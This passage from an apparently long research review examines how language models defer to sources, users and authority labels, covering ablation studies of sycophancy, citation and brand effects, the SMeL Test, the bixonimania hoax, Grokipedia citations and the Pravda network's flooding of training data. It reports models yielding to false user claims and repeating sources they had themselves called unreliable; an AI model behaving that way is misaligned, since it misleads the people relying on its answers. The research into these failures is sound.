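h is the list of activations and v is the direction. The product h · v multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, which measures how far h extends along v. In two dimensions, if h is (5, 5) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 7. Subtracting 7 times v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which no longer extends along v. The model continues its calculation from these altered numbers. If it now follows the false note less often, the direction helped to cause its deference.

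In three models, removing a direction changed the share of wrong answers by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | With the source note | With the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

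Removing the user direction did little to stop any of these models from following the false source, so an intervention against sycophancy could leave deference to sources almost unchanged. But the separation is incomplete, since removing the source direction in OLMo 3.1 reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. The method also failed to separate the two in OLMo 2, and no direction the researchers tried had a reliable effect in Gemma 4.

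Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found more overlap. In each of two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they set 1,000 of the billions of parameters to zero. They chose those that contributed most to examples of the model giving way to a user, while sparing those that mattered for ordinary answers. The altered models gave way to users less often, but they also followed experts, textbooks and tool results less often, even when these would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the selection with examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the chosen parameters were the same as in the original selection. When they used new examples of deference to users instead, 70–85% were the same.

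These findings are compatible. Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions are almost parallel, so they mostly measure the same thing. The researchers suggest that a large shared part represents the presence of an endorsement and a small separate part represents who made it. They did not test whether removing the source direction also makes a model ignore accurate sources, but the results of Shapira and colleagues give some reason to expect that it would.

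### Ranks, citations and nationalities

Models respond to only some kinds of information in a label. The rank of the person endorsing an answer often has a strong effect. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They added a line saying that someone thought a particular answer was right, and varied that person's rank in four steps. The medical ranks ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

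The clearest example is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. A wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points when attributed to a first-year student and by 35.6 points when attributed to a physician. The model also became more confident when given the physician's wrong suggestion. A correct suggestion attributed to a physician raised its accuracy by 38.1 points. Several other models showed less regular patterns, but suggestions attributed to higher-ranked sources generally had larger effects, both in raising accuracy and in lowering it.

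Mammen and colleagues conclude that models built to reason step by step are no less susceptible. Their method cannot show this, because they read the probabilities of the answer letters and never let the models write out their reasoning. Some of these models scored barely above chance without a suggestion, which is another sign that the test did not capture what they can do.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) tested the effect of academic citations. They built a benchmark, AuthorityBench, from 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Claims appeared alone, with a real citation, or with a fabricated one that gave an author, a year and a journal or other venue. Another language model judged whether each response was factually wrong.

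Averaged over true and false claims, any citation increased the errors of all seven models. Errors were most frequent when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. In that case, the error rate was 3.2 points (DeepSeek V3.2) to 22.3 points (Llama 3.1 8B) higher than for true claims without a citation. Simple deference cannot explain this increase, since a model that deferred to the citation would have correctly accepted the claim.

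In Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims, by up to 13.9 points in Llama. These three models apparently became more suspicious of any claim with a citation, true or false, and some suspicion is reasonable when the citation is fabricated. Half of the citations also came from a different field than the claim. The judging model gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so it may have counted an objection to an ill-fitting citation as an error about the claim. In the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, however, fabricated citations increased errors on both true and false claims.

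The prestige of the venue named in a made-up citation hardly mattered. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 venues into four tiers and found that error rates differed by at most 3.7 points between tiers, with no consistent order. Whether the citation came from the same field as the claim could matter far more. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7.0% of legal claims when the citation was also legal, and on 35.7% when it came from another field.

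A difference in the tasks may explain why a physician's rank matters and a journal's does not. The endorsements picked out one of several options on questions that the models often could not answer. The citations came with single claims, many of them easy, which a model could judge without comparing journals.

Models can also respond to facts about an author that have no bearing on reliability. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated their agreement with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics under each of ten conditions, including no source, "a person" and "a person from China". Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international relations.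 It gave one statement in favor of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should support the official position, which is an expectation about the author and doesn't weaken the argument.

A prestigious label can even reduce a claim's influence. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) reports that four models moved further toward clearly false claims as the named source became more authoritative, though the shift was a modest one to two points for the most authoritative source, the World Health Organization. With absolutist claims, more authoritative sources moved the models further away. Perhaps the label is less believable in those cases because such sweeping statements seem out of character for a careful institution.

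### Real publishers

A real newspaper, unlike an invented registry, has a record that a model may have learned about in training. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but named different outlets, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favored some outlets over others. They had similar favorites, perhaps because their training data overlapped.

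Some of these preferences depended sensibly on the subject. When the models chose among research papers, they picked the one labeled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health, but only 19% if they were about computer vision. Other preferences made little sense. The models treated a source's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date. Telling the models to disregard the source mostly didn't work.

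*Brand-as-Memory* uses images of news pages to compare the influence of a publisher's name with that of the article beneath it. In the main experiment, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes or no to the question "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" The results are given as the log-odds of "yes" (the natural logarithm of the odds), so zero means an even chance. Changing only the name at the top of the page moved the log-odds from +6.3 for *The New York Times* (a probability of about 99.8%) to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer* (about 1%).

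The researchers also wrote two versions of each article. Both contained the same facts, but one cited named people and public records while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational phrasing. The average results were:

| Publisher | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Four reputable outlets | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Four disreputable outlets | −1.0 | −4.2 |

Changing the publisher moved the score by about 5.8, and changing the sourcing moved it by about 3.3. A poorly sourced article from a reputable outlet therefore scored higher than a well-sourced one from a disreputable outlet. The model could recognize good sourcing, because it answered correctly when asked whether an article cited specific sources or records.

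The researchers describe this as trusting the masthead over the evidence, but their question makes that result likely because it asks about the news source, and one badly sourced article is limited evidence against a newspaper with a long record. The brand also had an effect under four other wordings, though the size of the effect varied. Instructing the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the brand's advantage by 89%, so most of the effect depends on how the model interprets its task.

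The ratio ranged from 0.4 to 3.4 across seven vision-language models, and the brand outweighed the sourcing in five of them. A web domain alone outweighed the sourcing in four models, the page's layout in only one small model, and an author's name in none. The layout result agrees with the modest effects of style in the previous section, although the page designs tested here are only a few of the forms a text can take.

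The main model's ranking of outlets was also mostly accurate by an outside standard. Its correlation with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, was 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement), though that figure is uncertain because it covers only eight outlets. The model made some clear mistakes, such as placing the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of the website's order. *Brand-as-Memory* therefore treats the preference as mostly warranted, with errors about particular outlets.

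### When it is reasonable to defer to a label

Nobody can investigate every claim, and people rightly give more weight to a physician than to a first-year student. Whether a model gains from doing the same depends on how often the label comes with a correct answer. The DeepSeek-R1 example allows a rough calculation. The model scored 54.3% alone, 92.4% when the physician was always right and 18.7% when the physician was always wrong. If physicians were right about 80% of the questions, its expected score would be:

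> 0.8 × 92.4% + 0.2 × 18.7% = 77.7%

The model would do much better by deferring to the physicians than by answering alone. The two approaches would do equally well if the physicians were right roughly 48% of the time. This assumes that the physicians' mistakes are spread evenly over questions that are easy and hard for the model.

The calculation changes if anyone can claim to be a physician. Suppose real physicians are right 80% of the time and impostors always endorse a wrong answer. The label then helps only if more than about 60% of the people who use it are real physicians. In the experiments, the models had no way to estimate that share. On the open web, it could be low for the labels that models follow most, because impostors have the most reason to use them.

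Tests that contain only false labels can make deference look worse than it is. Kumar and Chopra counted flips only among questions that the models had first answered correctly, so every flip made a right answer wrong. They acknowledge that a fuller test should also measure whether models use accurate sources well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low flip rate could mean that it judges sources well, or only that it seldom changes its answers.

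Shapira and colleagues tested how commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded to correct and incorrect suggestions on exam questions. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had at first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a trustworthy source, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 resisted users well but must have rejected many useful corrections, while Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything from a source that sounded reliable. Neither model showed the wide gap between strong and weak sources that a more discerning model would show.

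Models respond to a stated record of accuracy. When Shapira and colleagues described a source as having been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, the models followed its wrong answer more often as the figure rose. That is sensible if the figure is true, but the figure came from the same prompt as the answer. Shapira and colleagues argue that it is fairest to judge a model's change of answer by whether the evidence available at the time justified it, since even a good source is sometimes wrong. They do not propose a general rule for how much weight a source should get.

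The answer depends partly on who controls the label. A web page's author can write "verified" on it, but if search software attaches the address from which it fetched the page, the author can't change that address just by editing the page. Even then, a similar-looking name may mislead a model. Khan and colleagues found that models usually gave a publisher's web address or social media handle about as much credit as the publisher's name when it resembled that name, and they warn that impersonators could exploit this.

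Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models distinguish a result they obtained themselves from somebody's report of one. In one condition, the model called a lookup tool that returned a wrong answer. In the other, the user merely told the model that a tool had returned that answer. The tool's result was among the strongest influences in the study, which is reasonable because the tool was described as looking up the correct answer. But most models followed the user's report nearly as often, although they had no evidence that anyone had used the tool.

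## Do models act on what they know about sources?

Models often rate sources correctly but still rely on the bad ones. In a test of ten models from 2025, all of them could distinguish better sources from worse ones. Yet nine of them repeated figures from an anonymous forum, a piece of fan fiction or an unsigned rant more than 90% of the time, even though the prompt told them to discard less trustworthy sources. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the bad one, which shows that they could make some use of their ability to judge sources.

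### How well models rate news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared six models' ratings of news sites with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff judge sites on criteria such as editorial standards and openness about ownership. They sampled 7,715 English-language domains and analyzed 2,286, since many of the other sites had closed or blocked automated downloads. Each model read the text of an outlet's homepage and called the outlet reliable or unreliable, without a definition of either word.

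The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the unreliable outlets. They made more mistakes about the reliable ones, especially those on the political right. Llama 4 Maverick rated 35% of reliable outlets unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32%. The researchers could also compare the models with Media Bias/Fact Check for 916 outlets. The models often matched more than 90% of its "high" and "low" credibility ratings but disagreed about outlets in the middle.

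Loru and colleagues doubt that this agreement reflects judgment. They think the models may rely on word associations and other patterns from training. One of them put it more bluntly in Scientific American: "Where a human judges, a model correlates." The group coined the term "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible output replaces verification.

Part of the study's evidence is the keywords that the models gave for their ratings, such as "local news" and "evidence-based" for reliable outlets, and "conspiracy", "trump" and "biden" for unreliable ones. But the researchers had asked for such keywords in their prompt, which appears in an earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). A model would therefore have listed keywords even if it had recognized an outlet by name or weighed its reporting carefully. To show that the words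 caused the ratings, the researchers would have had to change the words on a page and see whether the rating changed.

In a second, more informative experiment, the models saw only an outlet's web address, and their ratings were nearly as good as when they saw its homepage. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with the address alone. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models had evidently retained a good deal of information about these outlets, or about what other people had written about them. Using it falls short of verification but is more than word association, because an outlet's reputation is information about its provenance. A librarian who distrusts a tabloid because of its reputation also relies on memory. However, such memory cannot help with a site the model has never encountered.

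Loru and colleagues also compared software agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 volunteers who had no training in assessing news. Both groups chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and judged whether the outlet was reliable. On 27 Italian outlets, the agents rated unreliable every outlet that NewsGuard did, but also many that NewsGuard considered reliable. The volunteers' judgments had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

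Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually put ownership transparency among their top three criteria, while the volunteers rarely did and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The agents' stated criteria therefore emphasized provenance more than the volunteers' did, and form less. Loru and colleagues attribute the volunteers' emphasis on accuracy to reasoning and the agents' to patterns learned in training, but the experiment recorded only choices and verdicts, so it cannot show what process produced them. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a model can agree with experts without having checked anything.

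### The SMeL Test

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined how models treat sources of different quality when completing a task. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could know about them from training. They gave each a fact, such as an agency's budget, and had GPT-4o write it up in the styles of seven sources: *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, *The New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and an unattributed writer who rambles about conspiracy theories.

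In one example, the *Britannica* entry gives a fictional disability institute an annual budget of $11 billion, while a mother in the fan fiction remembers reading somewhere that it had $9.5 billion. Each document came with the web address of its supposed source or an "unknown" label, and appeared among irrelevant web pages that imitated search results. The prompt told the model to evaluate the sources and "discard those that are less trustworthy".

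The models then faced three tasks:

- **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only one document answers the question, and it comes from 4chan, fan fiction or the unattributed writer. The model should reply "I don't know".
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different numbers. The model should give the reliable document's number, and "I don't know" counts as an error.
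- **Filtering a summary.** A reliable and an unreliable document contain different facts, and the model writes a summary. It makes an error if another model, acting as grader, finds the unreliable document's fact in the summary.

The table gives average error rates, calculated from the published results for 4chan, fan fiction and the unattributed writer. It leaves out Reddit, which Ahdritz and Kleiman class as potentially trustworthy.

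| Model | Reasons before answering | Dubious source | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 99.5% | 17.3% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 | No | 93.4% | 16.3% | 60.9% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 98.7% | 4.3% | 25.0% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 97.4% | 3.5% | 31.2% |
| o3 | Yes | 99.7% | 6.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 51.8% | 6.9% | 10.0% |

No model had an error rate below 35% on any of the dubious sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 37.3% for 4chan and 71.3% for fan fiction.

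Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better on all three tasks, but the advantage is clear only for contradictions. OpenAI's o3 repeated lone dubious sources as often as GPT-4o did, and it included more unreliable facts in its summaries. Larger models were not reliably better either. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters was clearly better than the 4-billion version only at resolving contradictions involving the unattributed writer, and Llama 3 70B did no better than the 8-billion version on contradictions overall.

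Models sometimes label a source unreliable in their written reasoning and then use its claims anyway. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction is "not a factual source" and that it should use the document with caution. Its draft then mentioned that the agency might run grant programs, which only the fan fiction had described, and its final summary named the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program."

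The test cannot show whether the models responded to the source labels or to the form of the text, because the two always matched. Documents with a britannica.com address were written in encyclopedic prose, and those with a fan fiction address were written as stories. The documents also all had the same actual origin, since GPT-4o wrote them.

### Real news articles

A second version of the contradiction task used real articles, whose style offered fewer clues. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same subject from sites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. They chose pairs with similar wording, published within five days of each other. Llama 3.3 70B then inserted a trivial contradiction into each pair, such as one about the color of a politician's shirt.

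Llama 3.3 70B's error rate rose from 32.3% on the invented documents to 43.1% on the real articles, GPT-4o's from 20.3% to 28.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 9.3% to 24.0%. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the articles were harder to tell apart because both were written as news. If so, the models had relied partly on form in the original test, since they could still have used the labels to identify the Reuters article.

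Other differences may have contributed. The competing article's source was given as unknown, which is less informative than the address of a fan fiction site. Llama's error rate was already between 30% and 43% on the invented documents by the unattributed writer, so it was hardly higher on the real articles. GPT-4o's rate in those cases was only 11–17%, so there is a larger increase to explain.

Gemini's result is also less damaging than it looks, because it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time and gave a wrong answer in only about 2% of cases. When asked to explain one refusal, it said that the articles disagreed about whether Colin Powell's shirt was yellow or pink, and that the Reuters article was more trustworthy. Ahdritz and Kleiman treat this as a failure to act on a correct judgment. But Powell could have worn both shirts in five days, and a reader may trust Reuters more without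 being sure that it is right about the shirt.

### Suspicious statistics in later models

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models, though it concerned the quality of a source's evidence rather than its identity. In the experiment, six models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimate the same number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, one source, an analyst, describes a plausible method but gives impossible statistics. For example, the analyst reports from 2,400 accounts that retention is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. With that many accounts, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, more than 50 times as wide.

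Pradhan and Goley first gave the models the analyst's claim alone and asked them to act as statistical reviewers. They then measured the analyst's influence on the models' estimates in the full chat. If the four sources had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%. These are the results for three models in two of the three scenarios:

| Model and scenario | Found the flaw when reviewing the claim alone | Influence with no statistics | Influence with valid statistics | Influence with impossible statistics |
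|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.5, customer retention | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, customer retention | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Opus 4.5, disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5, disease prevalence | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4, disease prevalence | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that models give impossible statistics nearly as much credit as valid ones. That is true on average across models and scenarios, but in the retention scenario the impossible interval gave the analyst almost no extra influence over these three models, though they did not penalize the analyst for it. The disease scenario is better evidence of a gap between what models know and how they act. Opus and Sonnet nearly always recognized an implausibly high correlation when they reviewed it on its own, yet it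 increased the analyst's influence in the chat. GPT-5.4 usually missed that flaw even in review, so its result may reflect a lack of knowledge.

The models sometimes failed to check the statistics, and sometimes checked them but ignored the result. In the retention scenario, Opus questioned the impossible interval in its written reasoning 15.4% of the time, and in 65% of those cases it still endorsed the analyst. In one chat, the analyst put retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at about 82%. Sonnet wrote that "Something seems off" about the interval, but still estimated 52–55%.

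The activations of two open models suggest that the models usually did not check the claim, at least before they began to reason in writing. When the models saw only the claim, a simple classifier trained on their activations in one scenario could mostly separate valid from impossible statistics in another. Its average scores were 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. When the models saw the full chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56.

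Telling models to verify that the statistics were consistent helped some of them. In Pradhan and Goley's index, 0 means a model follows the other sources and 1 means it follows the analyst. The instruction lowered Opus's index from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley describe the effect of such prompts as blanket skepticism, which fits Sonnet better than Opus, because Sonnet's index fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones.

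### Why a model might use a source it distrusts

Ahdritz and Kleiman think models have trouble not copying information from their context, and their results fit this explanation. When two documents disagreed, o3 usually chose the reliable one, so it must have had some way to rank them. But it repeated an unreliable document almost every time when that was the only relevant one. It apparently used source quality to choose between answers but not to decide whether to answer. The preferences in *Whose Facts Win?* also came from choices between two records, which may be where models use source quality best.

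Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found that a suggested answer attracts small models even if its source is worthless. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)", and measured how much the probability of the suggested answer changed. They also attributed hints to a predictor with a stated accuracy. If a question has four options and the predictor's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the correct adjustment is:

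> odds after the hint = odds before × 3r ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the predictor's accuracy. At 25% the multiplier is 1, so the hint should change nothing. At 0% the multiplier is 0, so the model should rule the answer out. Two small reasoning models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, moved substantially toward the hinted answer in both cases. They did move away from an answer when the hint said it was wrong, so they understood a direct denial but did not draw the same conclusion from the predictor's record.

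Other models make more use of a stated record, as Shapira and colleagues found. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), which used the same three levels of stated accuracy, four models adopted the source's wrong answer at these rates:

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
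| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude responded to a source's stated record, while GPT and Qwen hardly did. Qwen was about as likely to follow a source that was usually wrong as one that was usually right. Copying may therefore explain more of the problem in some models than in others.

The wording of the SMeL Test's prompt offers another explanation. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that they told models to ignore any source that was not clearly trustworthy, but in the prompt they print, they invite the model to consult the supplied documents and ask it to discard the "less trustworthy" ones. This instruction is milder and depends on comparing the documents. In the first task, only one document answers the question and the rest are irrelevant, so a model could reasonably take that document to be the best available.

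The prompt for the first two tasks also demanded "nothing but the answer", so the models could give only the bare figure or "I don't know". They couldn't say, as a careful person might, that the $9.5 billion budget comes from a fan fiction story and that nothing else confirms it. If a reader has to guess, the story's figure is still better than a random number, because fiction about institutions sometimes borrows real facts. Models that gave the figure failed to follow the instruction to be selective, but this doesn't prove that they believed the story.

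That demand also kept models such as GPT-4o from assessing the sources in writing before they answered. Reasoning models could do so, which probably explains much of their advantage on contradictions. But reasoning did not stop o3 from repeating a dubious source when it was the only one. Pradhan and Goley tested four models with reasoning on and off, and in both modes the models gave impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones.

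These explanations all assume that the model has rated the source correctly. A 2026 benchmark called Learn2Discern tests that assumption by attributing altered answers to real news sites with known reliability scores. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the benchmark separates poor estimates of a site's reliability from failure to use a correct estimate. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that the models discerned reliability at close to chance and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. This is much worse than the agreement with NewsGuard that Loru and colleagues found, perhaps because their models only had to sort outlets into two groups, and many of the outlets were easy to recognize. A model that can identify a conspiracy site may still be unable to tell a reliable newspaper from one that is only popular.

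## What has happened when chatbots met authoritative-looking falsehoods online?

Commercial chatbots have repeated falsehoods presented as research papers, encyclopedia entries and news reports. In the best-documented cases, little or no reliable material existed on the same subject. Researchers call this a data void, a search topic with so little good material that poor material fills the results. Data voids make it hard to tell how much the respectable form contributed, because a chatbot with only one source may follow it whatever it looks like. In the SMeL Test, most models followed their only source even when it was fan fiction.

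### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Its main symptom was pink eyelids from too much blue light. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team described it in two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that she also invented a researcher and a university because she expected AI systems to give more credit to researchers at universities.

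Both papers look like medical research. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues, 2024), reports a randomized trial with ethical approval, p-values and nine references. But anyone who read either paper closely would have known it was a joke. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), describes its 92% accuracy as impressive because "this entire paper is made up". The trial recruited "Fifty made-up individuals", and the funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The papers also give blue light a wavelength of 500–700 nanometers, a range that actually runs from green to red.

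Chatbots nevertheless described the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* reports that Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose, said it affected one person in 90,000.

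The order of events matters for explaining these answers:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The team publishes its first blog post |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe the condition as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The preprint server posts the first paper |
| 6 May 2024 | The server posts the second paper |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal, *Cureus*, publishes an article that mentions the condition |
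| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second paper |

KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, and NDTV reports that Gemini answered the same day. KevinMD says the first paper appeared a month earlier, but the preprint server's record shows that it received the paper on 15 April and posted it on 26 April. If the date of the answers is right, neither chatbot could have found the condition in a preprint, so the form of a scientific paper cannot explain their answers. They could have drawn only on the blog posts, which were on a site where anyone can publish, and on whatever the question implied.

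Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 appears in the first preprint's abstract, so Perplexity probably drew on that paper, unless a blog post had already given the same number. The abstract reads like any other, and the open admissions come only later in the paper. If the search system supplied only the abstract, those admissions never reached the model, and it could not weigh the jokes against the scientific form.

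Chatbots seem to have been less ready to offer the invented condition when other explanations were available. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbot began with conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out the common causes and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. When a user asked about the condition by name, every page about it came from the team that had made it up. This comparison suggests that the lack of alternatives was a major reason chatbots repeated the falsehood, but it rests on her recollection of some conversations rather than a count. The experiment also had no control condition, such as a second invented disease described only in forum posts, to separate the effect of the sources' form from other causes.

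### A citation and its retraction

Some human readers also took the condition seriously. Three dermatologists in India studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). In their discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the problem and said research into its mechanism was underway.

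Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made chatbots more confident that the disease was real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible, but she doesn't report how often chatbots accepted the disease as real before and after the article. The article gave the claim a better label but added no evidence, because the dermatologists were relying on the hoax and had not observed the condition themselves. The hoax and the article therefore count as one witness under the historians' rule about copied chronicles.

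*Cureus* retracted the article 16 months later. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. It adds that the editors no longer have confidence in the "accuracy or provenance of the work", and that the authors disagree with the decision.

A retraction changes an article's standing but not its form. This notice is a separate document with its own identifier, and the article's sentence about bixonimania is unchanged. If a search system retrieves the article without the notice, the text gives the model no sign of the retraction. If a model learned from the article in 2025, when the paper was still in good standing, its developer would have to correct it with newer data or have it look up the paper's status. The notice identifies no error in the measurements of the 250 patients, so it is a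 reason to distrust the paper but doesn't show that each of its findings is false.

The preprints stayed online for almost two years. Smithsonian magazine reports that the server has taken down both papers. The server's notice for the second one, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), cites "fabricated and non-authentic content" and still lists the invented authors.

Chatbots' answers about bixonimania changed after Osmanovic Thunström wrote publicly about the experiment, according to NDTV. A Google spokesperson attributed Gemini's original answer to an earlier model. Newer models may be more careful, but their correct answers don't prove it, because a search for bixonimania now returns news reports that call it a hoax. A model that treated every source as reliable would probably also get the answer right.

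### Grokipedia as a source

Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia, looks respectable but has weaker sourcing than Wikipedia. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes a later comparison of nearly 18,000 articles on subjects that both encyclopedias cover. Many of the Grokipedia articles closely resembled their Wikipedia counterparts, but a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning. A citation to Grokipedia may therefore lead to an article much like Wikipedia's or to a very different one.

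*The Guardian* brought the issue to wide attention in January 2026 by testing GPT-5.2, then the newest model behind ChatGPT. Tech Digest's *Musk's Grokipedia content begins appearing in ChatGPT replies* reports that the model cited Grokipedia nine times across more than a dozen questions. It did so on obscure topics, including for claims about the historian Richard Evans that *The Guardian* had already refuted, according to Digibangla Tech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI’s Grokipedia in Responses*. It did not cite Grokipedia on the attack on the US Capitol or on HIV and AIDS. This pattern would be expected if Grokipedia fills data voids, but the journalists chose the questions and asked too few to estimate how often ChatGPT cites it.

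Two marketing firms used much larger samples and got very different results. Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 of ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts (about 1.9%), as beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reports. Profound estimated that Grokipedia received 0.01–0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns*.

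The first figure is a share of answers and the second a share of citations, but that doesn't explain the gap between them. If 1.9% of answers each cited Grokipedia once, the average answer would need almost 100 citations for Grokipedia's share of citations to be 0.02%. The firms must have used different kinds of prompts or measured at different times. Neither figure shows how often ordinary users see Grokipedia cited.

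Ahrefs also found about 8,600 Gemini answers and 7,700 Copilot answers that cited Grokipedia, but only two from Perplexity. The gap between Copilot and Perplexity may be due more to the search systems that select the pages than to the models that read them.

These counts don't show why a chatbot used Grokipedia. Its encyclopedic form may have helped, but its many long entries also often match a question closely, and Wan and colleagues found that such relevance sways models. The counts also include answers in which the cited entry was accurate.

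### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently less to reach human readers than to flood the data that language models learn from. Critics call this tactic LLM grooming. The model's developers excluded the network's sites from their training data by domain, so they filtered by provenance and did not have to judge individual articles.

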